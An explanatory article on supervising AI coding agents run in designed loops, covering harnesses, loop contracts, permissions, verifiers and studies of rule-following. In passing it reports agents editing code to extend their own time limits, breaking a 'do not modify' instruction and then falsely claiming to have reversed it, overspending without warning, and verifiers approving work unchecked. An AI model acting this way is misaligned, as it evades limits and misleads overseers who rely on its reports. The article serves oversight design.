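# Human oversight of AI agents run inside designed control loops

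## How a designed agent loop works and where people supervise it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Its tools may include a file editor, a web browser, a command line or a company database, so it can change things that a chatbot can only write about. Human oversight of agents means supervising them closely enough to notice failures and correct them. In software development this used to happen almost automatically, because a developer typed a request, read the response and then typed the next request. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers still work this way. Others now build a system that starts the agent, checks its work and decides whether to run it again, and they review the results afterwards. Since June 2026, practitioners have called the design of such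 systems loop engineering.

### Two loops, one inside the other

The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a place to work. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses for programming. A run begins when the model receives a prompt and responds by requesting a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before responding again. This repeats until the model gives an answer that requests no tool. In its developer documentation, Anthropic counts each round trip as one turn. Listing the files in a folder may take one or two turns, while restructuring a program's login code and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls. This inner repetition is called the agent cycle. Every agent has it, whether or not anybody designs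 it, and the model normally ends it.

A designed loop is the outer system that a person builds to start, check, record and restart agent runs. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026), a programmer's uneasy essay on the practice, distinguishes it from ordinary use by what happens at the end of a run. In ordinary use, the model reports that it is done and a person reviews the work. In a designed loop, the report goes to other software, which decides whether the work is finished. If it is not, that software adds a message, opens a fresh session or passes the task to another machine. The loop designer is the person who sets the loop's goal, permissions, checks and stopping rules. The verifier is whatever decides if a run's work is acceptable, and may be a test, a rule, a second model or a person.

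In programming, a loop is a statement such as `while` or `for` that repeats written instructions until some condition fails, and anyone who can read the code can work out what each pass will do. A designed loop often has such a statement at its core, but the step it repeats is an agent run, and nobody has written down what the agent will do.

It is harder to distinguish a designed loop from a fixed prompt on a timer. Macedo, who also classified fifty published loops by hand, counts something as a loop only if the result of one turn changes the next action (*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, 2026). By that test, a prompt that summarises new messages every morning without using the previous morning's summary is just a scheduled prompt. Yet *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide by Anthropic's Claude Code team, lists the same kind of summary as an example of work for a loop. Lulla and colleagues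 also require only a trigger and a stop condition that a machine can check, and treat memory between runs as a mark of good engineering. Macedo's test is more useful for supervision because, when runs feed one another, a mistake on Monday can affect Tuesday's work, and a person who inspects only Tuesday's run will not see where the problem began.

### A nightly repair loop

Suppose a software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change, and runs automated tests on it all day. At two each morning, a loop reads the list of failed tests and the notes from earlier nights, then picks 20 failures that look repairable. For each one, it starts an agent that drafts a fix in a separate copy of the code, so that the agents cannot overwrite one another's files. A second agent, with different instructions, checks the draft against the project's written rules and runs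 the tests again. Drafts that pass become pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can read, comment on, and accept or refuse. If the second agent keeps rejecting a draft, the loop adds the case to a list for people and takes another failure in its place. Before it ends, the loop records what it tried, what passed and what remains open.

When the team arrives, 20 proposed changes are waiting. None of them has reached the team's product, because only a person can merge a change into the main code. The merge is an approval gate, a point the loop cannot pass until a person authorises the next action.

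The team is invented and its numbers are illustrative. The design closely follows a loop that Osmani (2026) describes in *Loop Engineering*, which he runs every morning on his own projects. One agent drafts, another reviews, and a file carries the state from one day to the next. The team's loop passes Macedo's test because the notes from each night change the work done the following night.

### From a line of shell script to a named practice

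Such systems descend from a one-line shell command that Huntley published in July 2025 in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*. The command feeds a prompt file to Claude Code, waits for the run to end and feeds in the same file again, without limit. A model can hold only so much text at once, and Huntley found that results got worse as that space filled up. In each run, the model therefore starts with the space empty, takes one item from a plan on disk, does it and updates the plan before the run ends. Information carries over from one run to the next through the files.

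While using the technique to build a new programming language, CURSED, Huntley watched the output for patterns of bad behaviour and changed the prompt when he saw one. He often threw away the to-do list and had the agent write another. Some mornings he woke to code that did not compile, and had to choose between discarding the night's work and writing new prompts to fix it.

Toolmakers then built the idea into their products. According to Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code gained `/loop`, a command for recurring runs, in March 2026. In April Codex added goals with machine-checkable completion conditions, and in May Claude Code followed with a `/goal` command. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that he no longer prompts Claude and that "My job is to write loops". On 7 June Peter Steinberger, author of the open-source agent tool OpenClaw, told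 developers to design loops that prompt their agents, in a post that had more than eight million views by mid-July. Osmani named the practice the same day and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

Many engineers were unimpressed by loop engineering, and some called it "a renamed cron job", cron being the program that has long started commands on a timetable on Unix computers. A good deal of evidence supports them. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz collected roughly 210 replies from practitioners, and most of the concrete examples were jobs that start on a timer or after some event. Some developers also suspect the AI companies of promoting a habit that makes customers buy more computing. In the comments on Orosz's post, Lulla and colleagues found the reply that the scheduling is old but the job is now done by an agent, which is non-deterministic. The same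 prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, so the job needs guardrails that a fixed script does not.

Both sides can be right, but the reply matters more for oversight than the objection does. Someone who has read a script knows roughly what it will do overnight, whereas reading a prompt shows only what the agent is supposed to do. Approving the design in advance was most of the supervision that an ordinary scheduled job needed, but it is a much smaller part of supervising an agent.

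It is not yet known whether loops deliver what their advocates promise. Lulla and colleagues reviewed eleven practitioner sources and found large claims with no published data behind them, such as the claim that agents write about 1,300 pull requests a week at the payments company Stripe. Much of the agreement among those sources also comes from Osmani's posts, which several of the others build on or cite.

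### What the person hands over

Loops differ in how much they take over from a person. The Claude Code team at Anthropic distinguishes four kinds in its guide, each with its own hand-off.

| Kind of loop | What starts it | What ends it | What the person hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | The model judges that it has finished or needs more information | The check |
| Goal-based | A person's prompt | The agent reaches the goal or a limit on turns | The stop condition |
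| Time-based | A time interval | A person cancels it, or the work is complete | The trigger |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with nobody present | Each task ends at its goal; the routine runs until a person turns it off | The prompt |

In turn-based work, the familiar kind, a developer might ask for a "like" button. The agent writes it, runs the tests and returns it, and the developer tries it out before writing the next prompt. Anthropic advises developers to write down the checks they would otherwise make by hand so that the agent can run more of them itself, but the developer still looks at every result.

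In a goal-based loop, the developer defines when the work is done, for instance when a web page reaches a performance score of 90 or above, with a limit of five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition has been met and sends the agent back if it hasn't. Osmani (2026) points out in *Practical Loop Engineering* that the second model reads only the session transcript to check whether the agent has met the stated rules, and does not assess the quality of the work.

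A time-based loop might check a pull request every five minutes, respond to reviewers' comments and repair failed builds. Proactive loops give the agent the most independence. In Anthropic's example, a routine searches a feedback channel every hour for bug reports and continues until it has dealt with each one, and the agent can act without asking for permission. The designer wrote the general instruction once, and whoever files a report sets the particular task. The nightly repair loop is also proactive in this sense, although its designer kept the approval gate at the end.

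Ronacher writes that in such a loop he is no longer sure what his role is, beyond passing messages between machines. He has had good results using loops to translate existing code into another language, and he thinks they suit performance experiments and security scans. He has had little success using them for code that has to last, partly because he wants to be able to explain what he ships without asking a model. He fears a gap between what a loop has produced and what the people responsible understand of it, which Osmani calls comprehension debt.

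### In, on and out of the loop

An older vocabulary classifies automated systems by the human's role. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, applied it to armed robots. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, the robot acts without human input. Human Rights Watch added that an on-the-loop weapon is in effect out of the loop when its supervision is very limited, a qualification that applies well outside warfare.

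Software developers use the same terms but have changed the meaning of one. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) describes a human in the loop as a gatekeeper who inspects the code as the agent produces it, perhaps line by line. People outside the loop say what they want and leave the agents to make it. A human on the loop builds and maintains the specifications, checks and guidance under which the agents work. Morris calls these the harness, a broader use of the word than the one above. When the output is bad, someone in the loop corrects it, while someone on the loop changes the system that produced it.

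Morris prefers the position on the loop because agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so anyone who has to approve it becomes a bottleneck. That is a fair point about throughput, but being "on the loop" in his sense doesn't give a person the power to override a run in progress. A designer who improves the nightly loop every Friday is on the loop by his definition, yet has no way to stop a bad run on Tuesday. In the weapons sense, the same designer would be out of the loop. When a company says its staff remain "on the loop", one has to find out which sense it means.

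A single label also doesn't fit a whole system, because people's involvement changes over time. Nobody watches the nightly loop at two in the morning. At nine, a team member is in the loop when deciding which changes to merge. On Friday, the designer rewrites the second agent's instructions. Looking at what a person can do at each point in a run is more informative than labeling the whole system.

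### Before, during and after a run

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw their cases from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. They argue that a user who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion as well as labour. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap. They divide the oversight that can address this gap into steering the agent before it runs, monitoring it during the run and auditing it afterwards.

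Steering includes hard limits, such as which folders the agent may open, how much computing it may use and which actions need approval. It also includes guidance, such as background, a revised plan or part of the solution. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much guidance to give. When the prompt was sparse, the agent filled in the method with its own assumptions, but a full prompt supplied so much of the method that success was little evidence of the agent's ability. Writing full prompts for every task would cancel the benefit of delegating. Steering can also pass the designer's errors on to the agent. Huntley noticed only after a month that his specification for CURSED defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes, and by then the loop had wasted a lot of time on it.

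Monitoring means watching the run and stepping in while problems can still be corrected. It is the most demanding of the three, because the person has to pick out what matters while the agent keeps acting. Passi and Singh think a few well-chosen cues work better than a full display of everything the agent does. One of the scientists used a simple plot of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. A person can check the plot at a glance, but it can miss errors. An agent that mixed up two numbering conventions could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The laboratory does not watch its agents continuously, so this plot shows what a good cue looks like but does not test live monitoring.

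Auditing means reconstructing from the records what the agent did and judging whether it was right. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. But when the scientists looked at how the agent had got them, they found that it had never computed an average for each fly. It had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be near the true mean. Reading the records is slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words.

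What a person can achieve at any of these moments depends on four conditions listed by Passi and Singh: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. Suppose a member of the nightly loop's team happens to be awake and has a command that stops the loop. To use the command well, she has to know how these agents tend to fail. Huntley, for example, found that Claude tended to write minimal and placeholder code. She also has to see which of the 20 drafts are failing in this way, and she needs controls that can halt those drafts without discarding the rest.

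In the products that Passi and Singh examined, builders (the companies that make the model or agent product) put the most effort into intervention, some into control, and the least into knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh therefore reject the idea that the user can be the safety mechanism, and divide the responsibility between builders and deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use.

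The scheme describes a person who delegates a task and can check on it. In a designed loop, however, one act of steering affects every later run, including any mistakes the person made. The loop runs when nobody is there, so nobody monitors it unless the designer has set it to alert someone. Changes to audit pile up, at 20 a night in the repair loop, and auditing them competes with the team's other morning work.

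### How many projects run such loops

Lulla and colleagues searched open-source software in August 2026 to find out how far the practice had spread. They started with 36,710 actively maintained repositories in ten programming languages, and 36,487 remained after they removed duplicates and any they could not reach. They looked in these for files that start one of eight agent tools on a schedule or after an event, and for other traces such as budgets, memory files and instructions for a verifier. In a selected group of repositories, they also checked the history of certain files for the regular updates that a loop would leave.

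This produced 256 candidate repositories. Claude Code judged whether each one ran an autonomous loop, a second model tried to refute that judgement, and a researcher checked the labels against archived records of the runs. He confirmed loops in 217, or 0.59% of all the repositories analysed, found none in 33, and could not decide on six. He had read the models' verdicts first, so his judgements were not independent of theirs.

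Of the 217 loops, 180 ran mainly in response to events in the repository, and most of those reviewed pull requests automatically. Another 21 ran on a schedule, and 15 ran on both. The typical loop in the sample therefore comments on code that somebody has proposed, and a loop like the nightly one, which writes the code, is probably less common. Some of the 217 might not count as loops under Macedo's feedback test. Across the 256 inspected repositories, Claude Code's annotations recorded information carried over between runs in only 35, a verifier in 76, and a limit on spending or turns in 101.

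The researchers also found that a run's reported status can mislead the people supervising it. GitHub, which hosts the repositories, marked some runs as successful although the agent had never started. One project's workflow for sorting bug reports had run 6,290 times, and the agent did no work in any of the runs the researchers examined.

A search of this kind misses a great deal. The built-in `/loop` command and timers on a developer's computer leave no trace in a repository. GitHub also lets individual users switch on automatic reviews in their account settings, which the search could not check. Lulla and colleagues read only the main branch of each project, recognised only eight tools and had no access to companies' internal systems, the source of the boldest claims about loops. They did not inspect a sample of the repositories without a match, so they cannot estimate how many loops they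 missed, and 0.59% is best read as a lower bound for this sample.

Human supervision was even harder to detect, because a developer who watches a run and stops it by hand leaves no record in the repository. Only ten of the repositories with a confirmed loop documented oversight, such as a rule about who must approve a change or when the loop should call a person.

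## Setting the goal and the agent's authority before the first run

Someone who prompts an agent by hand supervises it a little with each prompt, because each one can correct a misunderstanding of the last. In a designed loop, one decision applies to every later run, so writing the loop is itself a form of supervision. If the designer of the nightly repair loop forgets to rule out "fixing" a failed test by deleting it, that omission can spoil up to 20 drafts a night, or 100 in a working week, and each of them will look like a repair.

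Decisions made in advance can also become outdated. A reader of Osmani's newsletter commented that a loop locks in the designer's idea of success when it is written, and blamed most loop failures on criteria that had since become outdated. That is one person's impression, but the problem can easily arise. If the team stops supporting an old browser in March, the loop will still be repairing tests for that browser in April unless someone edits its instructions.

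### A contract in six parts

The developers of MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, run five agent loops that plan, write and review changes to their software, release them for testing and reconcile the records afterwards. Each loop has a written contract, which *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides into six parts. The contract for the nightly repair loop could read as follows.

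| Part | What the designer decides | In the nightly repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When a run may begin | It is two in the morning and the list holds a failed test that no other run has claimed |
| Context | What the agent must read afresh each time | The failed test, the current code, the project's written rules and the notes from earlier nights |
| Authority | What the agent may and may not do | It may edit its own copy of the code, run the tests and open a pull request. It may not change the failed test, merge anything or touch the live product |
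| Verifier | What counts as evidence of success | A new test run on the drafted version, and the second agent's verdict |
| Stop | When the loop must go no further | The code has changed since the run began, the failure does not recur, or the second agent keeps rejecting the draft |
| Write-back | What the loop records | The draft, the test results or the reason for stopping, filed so that a later run can find them |

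Pang and colleagues also give a short piece of pseudocode, a program written for human readers, that puts the parts in order. In plain words, a run goes like this:

1. The loop checks its trigger. If the condition does not hold, it ends without doing anything.
2. It claims the task by posting a record called a lease. If another run already holds the lease, it ends.
3. It gathers the context again from the current records.
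4. If a stop condition applies, it records the reason and ends.
5. The agent chooses an action that its authority permits, and the harness carries it out.
6. The verifier collects evidence about the result.
7. If the evidence is good enough, the loop records it and the task moves on. Otherwise the loop records what it found and stops.

The language model is needed only to interpret the context and choose the action. Checks against stored records settle the other decisions, so nothing depends on the model's own account of what it did. When information is missing or ambiguous, the run must stop, and the agent may not treat the gap as permission to do more.

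Some experimental evidence supports gathering the context afresh. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. They mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from it, they often drifted too. The nightly loop's agents read notes written by other agents, so a bad habit could spread in the same way.

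Macedo lists five parts of a loop: trigger, goal, verification, stopping rule and memory. He does not list authority as a separate part, and Pang and colleagues do not list the goal as one. At MewDesign, one loop drafts a plan that includes the goal, and a person must approve the plan before another loop may build it.

The evidence for the six-part contract is thin. It comes mainly from an audit by the system's main designer, which covered 50 records from three days in July 2026 and made no comparison with loops run in other ways. The audit shows that one company could operate loops under such contracts, but it provides little evidence about whether the contracts prevent harm.

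### Stating the goal

Osmani gives an example goal for an agent speeding up a web page. The agent must rework the code that loads the page's data until tests in a tool called Lighthouse show a performance score of at least 92 and the page's largest item appearing in under 1.8 seconds. It must not change the public interface of any hooks, which are functions that other parts of the program use. Each turn has to improve at least one measurement. The agent stops after two turns without progress, or after ten turns in total.

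Only the two numbers describe the result he wants. Much of the rest protects things an agent might damage while pursuing it. Without the sentence about hooks, an agent could reach a score of 92 by changing functions that other code depends on, and no one could tell from the score.

A goal such as "keep going until this UI design is good" gives a loop nothing to test, and Osmani would keep such work out of loops. Supervision before the run also includes deciding what to delegate. He readily hands over documentation and checks of test coverage, but watches closely when a task touches logins, security or money. A rule people have already written down can work well as an instruction. For example, his open-source project does not accept translations because its maintainers cannot maintain text in languages they do not speak, so a scheduled loop can close pull requests that add them.

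### What the agent may touch

Each loop's contract at MewDesign separately lists what the loop may and may not do. The planning loop may not write code or approve its own plan. The building loop may not go beyond the approved plan or merge release branches. The release loop may put an approved version into the test environment, but no loop may deploy to production, the live system that customers use. People also keep control of database migrations, payment logic and destructive clean-up. Pang and colleagues see little point in dividing work between two agents with different job titles if both have the same authority and information.

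What an agent can do depends largely on its credentials, the keys and passwords that other systems accept. If the repair agents have a key to the test database but not the production database, a mistaken command to delete customer records will fail. The agents should also have their own account. MewDesign's automation writes to GitHub through a person's account, so the records do not clearly separate people's work from agents' work. An agent that uses a person's login may also gain all of that person's permissions. In the nightly loop, the agents' account can open pull requests but cannot merge them.

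Each repair agent works in a worktree, a separate copy of the code in its own folder, but it may still be able to read other folders on the same computer, including one that holds passwords. A container or virtual machine, which gives the agent a restricted computer of its own, blocks more of this access. The designer can also restrict the network. The repair agents need only the repository and the server that supplies software packages, so the designer can block every other address. This prevents the agents from calling a live service by mistake, but also from looking up documentation that might have helped.

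### Enforced limits and written instructions

A designer can write "do not touch production" in the agent's instructions or withhold the production key. The two may look alike in a description of the loop, but they differ in what happens if the agent tries to touch production. The attempt fails if the agent lacks the key, but if only the instruction is in place, it succeeds and is discovered only afterward.

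Pang and colleagues apply roughly this test to their own loops, with mixed results. Software checks each approval against the exact version of the code it was given for. But the ban on going beyond the plan depends partly on which tools the harness offers and partly on written text, and they concede that some prohibitions are not enforced below the agent. The lease is a convention that loops are expected to follow, so two runs that check at the same moment could both claim a task. The company did not measure attempts to get around any of these limits.

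Even an enforced limit can fail if the agent can change the software that enforces it. Passi and Singh describe a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research from first idea to written paper. Users could set a maximum running time for experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A timer that ran under a separate account, where the agent had no permission to alter it, would have ended the experiments anyway. The same precaution makes sense for the permission settings, the loop's instructions and the tests, since an agent that can edit its tests can game them.

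### What the instructions leave out

Inside its limits, an agent still has to decide how to do the job, and it fills in whatever the instructions omit. This creates the goal-plan-execution gap. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Code to set up Microsoft's Azure cloud service for a development dataset. The agent did not check how big the dataset was, what the pricing tiers cost or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for a set-up that should have cost about $30.

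Smaller gaps are common. Osmani mentions an agent that might test a page only on a desktop computer and judge it fast enough, when the page's owner cares about its speed on phones. Reading the agent's plan first can catch some of this, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a plan does not guarantee reliable execution. An agent can drift from its goal through a series of steps that each look reasonable, and a check at the end may find the problem only after a lot of wasted work.

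The obvious remedy is to write more down, but that makes a run more expensive. In one small experiment at the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt than with a full one, but the full prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost.

Agents also break clear instructions. Another developer in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had reversed the change.

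Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these as high or critical severity, and constraint violations were among the most common types. More than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, and the nightly loop only fixes bugs. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection cannot show how often agents disregard an instruction.

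### How well agents follow written rules

Controlled tests give a better idea of the rate. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with several rounds of requests and 25 to 35 rules, and ran every task three times. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that the researchers could score. These figures overstate how well the models follow instructions, because they include rules a model would have followed anyway. The researchers therefore ran tasks with a rule left out to see what models do by default, and separately scored the rules that go against those defaults. Where these runs were inconclusive, they relied on their own labels. Every model did worse on these rules, by 5.8 percentage points on average. This score is the relevant one for a loop designer, since there is little reason to write a rule that agents would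 follow unprompted.

The exact percentages may be unreliable because a language model judged most of the results, and when Huang and colleagues substituted a different model, the two agreed on only 62% of a small sample. The gap between ordinary rules and those that oppose a model's habits is better supported, since it also appeared where a fixed program checked the results.

Where a designer puts a rule can also affect whether an agent follows it. In a smaller experiment with contradictory rules, Huang and colleagues found that agents tended to favour rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any request), the project's instruction file and the user's request. They usually passed over rules in the descriptions of tools and reusable skills.

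Agents follow a smaller share of their rules as a session gets longer. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 programming projects, each with about seven successive user requests and 91 rules in total. The models kept between 60.6% and 80.4% of the rules. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 82.4% in the first two requests to 76.2% in the ninth and tenth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.6% to 58.2%. The projects grew and some rules changed along the way, so length may not be the only cause. The best model kept every rule in only 12.7% of requests. Testing the finished program would have missed many of these failures, because Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2% of the required functions.

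Over a long session, agents kept following rules in a project's policy file more reliably than rules in the user's requests. They also had more trouble with a rule that replaced an earlier one than with a new rule. A designer who changes a rule should therefore edit the original and start a fresh session, so that the agent never sees the old version.

Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging conversation, telling them to include three things in every response and avoid five others. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time. A supervisor who checked only for the number would have concluded that the agent was still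 following its instructions. Of the four models with detailed data, three showed this pattern and Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline.

All of these were formatting rules, and Gamage did not test whether a ban on, say, disclosing passwords loses its effect at the same rate. Huang and colleagues found that agents were not especially likely to break prohibitions. The agents broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or limited something and 23.8% of those that required something, but the study did not track how these rates changed over a session.

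A rule can also disappear from the agent's view. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can hold, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company or a spending limit of $100, and later asked them for something the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule when it was in view, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of trials. In a sample of 81 trials with compaction, the models broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

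Compaction weakened company rules much more than general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. In a further test with three models, compaction did not weaken a rule in the system message, which the harness preserved in full. Restoring the rule after each compaction also reduced violations to zero. Chen made the summaries very short, so other harnesses may not produce a 30% rate.

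The nightly loop avoids some of these problems because it starts a new agent for each failed test, and each one reads the rules at the start. The models in these tests now have stronger successors, and Wen and colleagues found that stronger models lost less over long sessions. But an agent that kept a rule 95% of the time would still break it about once a night in a loop that drafts 20 changes. If one violation would do serious harm, the designer needs an enforced limit.

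### Dangers the designer did not foresee

Designers can't forbid every mistake in advance because they can't foresee everything an agent might do wrong. Some of MewDesign's rules came from incidents nobody had planned for. In one, a server accepted a request to deploy a new version, but the running system had not yet changed. The team then began requiring proof of which version was running.

Standard practice in computer security is to deny by default. The designer lists what the agent may do, and the harness refuses everything else. She then has to foresee only what the job needs, which is a much shorter list than everything that could go wrong. If she forgets a permission, the agent gets stuck and somebody can add it, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent does damage. Pang and colleagues follow the related principle of least privilege, which gives each loop only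 the authority its stage of the work requires.

Even under default denial, the repair agents have to edit code and run it, and those two permissions allow a very wide range of behaviour. The agent that overspent on Azure needed permission to create a database, so a list of allowed actions would have stopped it only if someone had also capped the price. Narrow permissions also block useful work, which tempts people to widen them. Pang and colleagues would give a loop more authority only when it has stronger verifiers and enough evidence to justify the added risk.

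## Automatic checks that decide whether the work is done

In the nightly repair loop, a second agent, the verifier, must approve each draft before the team sees it as a pull request. Lulla and colleagues found that practitioners stress this separation between doing the work and checking it more than any other part of a loop. Osmani says the verifier is the reason a person can walk away while the loop runs. Whether that is safe depends on what the verifier can detect and how often it is wrong.

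### Five levels of verification

Macedo arranges checks on a ladder of five levels, with the most rigorous first.

| Level | What decides | Example in the nightly repair loop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic check | A program with a fixed expected result | The failed test now passes | Any behaviour the test does not cover |
| 2. Rule | A program that compares the work with a written constraint | The draft changes no file in the test folder | A draft that obeys every rule and repairs nothing |
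| 3. Field result | What happens once the software is in use | Customers stop reporting the fault | Rare faults, and any harm done before the result arrives |
| 4. Model as judge | A language model's opinion, guided by a list of criteria | The second agent decides whether the draft repairs the cause of the failure | Plausible mistakes, especially ones the judge would make itself |
| 5. Human checkpoint | A person | A team member decides whether to merge the change | Whatever the person lacks the time or knowledge to notice |

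Macedo calls the first two levels the autonomous zone because software can run these checks immediately, with nobody present. Field results are just as objective but slow. He classes the human checkpoint as supervision, not automatic verification.

He warns mainly against treating a model's opinion as a deterministic result. This mistake is easy to make with the second agent in the nightly loop. Its test run is a level 1 check, but its decision about whether a draft follows a rule such as "keep functions simple" is an opinion. If the loop records both as "verified", the team cannot tell which kind of evidence it has. The record should also name the exact version of the code the agent checked, because any later edit makes the result out of date.

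A check that ranks high on the ladder can still be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited one kind of level 1 check, programs that mark answers to math questions. One program rejected half the correct answers in one category because their notation differed from the reference answer's. Across the audit, the programs accepted 16% of answers that were off by one.

A test can also repeat the mistake of the agent that wrote it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs for engineering calculations that agents had checked and submitted but that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. The model Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected test results. The nightly loop has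 some protection against this because people wrote the failed test before the agent started.

Even a sound check supports only a limited conclusion. If the failed test covers payments in euros, passing it gives no evidence about payments in yen. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) tested how well models interpret the results of such checks. In one of its studies, all 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others made judgments beyond their authority. A supervisor who reads an agent's summary of a check may therefore misunderstand the result even when the verdict is right.

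### What fifty published loops rely on

Macedo read all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of loop designs, and recorded the main form of verification in each. Half rely mainly on a deterministic check and a fifth on a rule, which puts 70% in the autonomous zone. Three loops wait for a field result, eleven (22%) depend on a model judge, and one depends on a person. These figures cover only the main check, and human approval appears somewhere in 36% of the loops, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions.

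Only 18% of the designs separate the maker from the checker, and 78% use a single agent. A single agent's work can still be checked independently if the agent runs a test that somebody else wrote. The separation matters most when a model judges the work, and most of the eleven loops that rely on a model's judgment have a separate checker or critic.

These percentages reflect one person's reading of one catalogue. Macedo inferred some entries from ambiguous text and accepts that another reader might classify some loops differently. The boundaries between levels allow for this, since he places an assertion at level 1 but also mentions tests at level 3. The catalogue also isn't a random sample, because it contains designs that people chose to publish, whether or not anyone runs them. Most of the 217 loops that Lulla and colleagues confirmed in real projects comment on pull requests, which largely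 means giving a model's opinion, so model judgement may well be more common in practice than in the catalogue.

### How many wrong changes get through

Suppose that 2 of the nightly loop's 20 drafts are wrong, and that the checker catches 80% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of right ones. On average, 0.4 wrong drafts and 17.1 right ones pass, so 0.4 out of 17.5 accepted changes, or about 2.3%, are wrong. If the checker catches only 40% of wrong drafts, 1.2 out of 18.3 accepted changes, or about 6.6%, are wrong. In a week with 100 accepted changes, human reviewers would have about seven faulty changes to find instead of about two.

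In general, if *w* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of right drafts that it rejects, then

share of accepted changes that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

The result depends on the drafting agent as much as on the checker. If half the drafts are wrong, about 17% of the changes that the same 80% checker lets through are wrong. A checker that is good enough for easy repairs can therefore be inadequate once the designer gives the loop harder ones.

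Assuming that a model catches 80% of faulty work would be optimistic. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided programming and data tasks among three agents: a planner that read the full requirements, an executor that wrote the code, and a verifier that gave the final verdict. A fixed grading program also checked the work. The verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the grader, with rates ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. They were less likely to reject good work, and every model did so in fewer than 19% of cases.

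The table applies these rates to the nightly loop, where 2 of 20 drafts are wrong and the checker rejects the same 5% of right drafts. The first row has no checker, so no drafts are rejected.

| Checker | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0 | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash's rate | 23% | 1.5 | 8.3% |
| Assumed weak checker | 40% | 1.2 | 6.6% |
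| Average rate in the study | 51% | 1.0 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini's rate | 64% | 0.7 | 4.0% |
| Assumed strong checker | 80% | 0.4 | 2.3% |

Kim and colleagues inspected 384 of the wrong approvals. Some verifiers had approved the work without opening the evidence, some had repeated the executor's claim to have finished, and some had started editing the code instead of judging it. In many other runs, the verifier gave no verdict. Counting those runs as rejections lowers the share of failing work that passed from 49.4% to 22.3%. A loop should therefore treat a missing verdict as a rejection, which blocks some good work but keeps unchecked drafts from passing by default.

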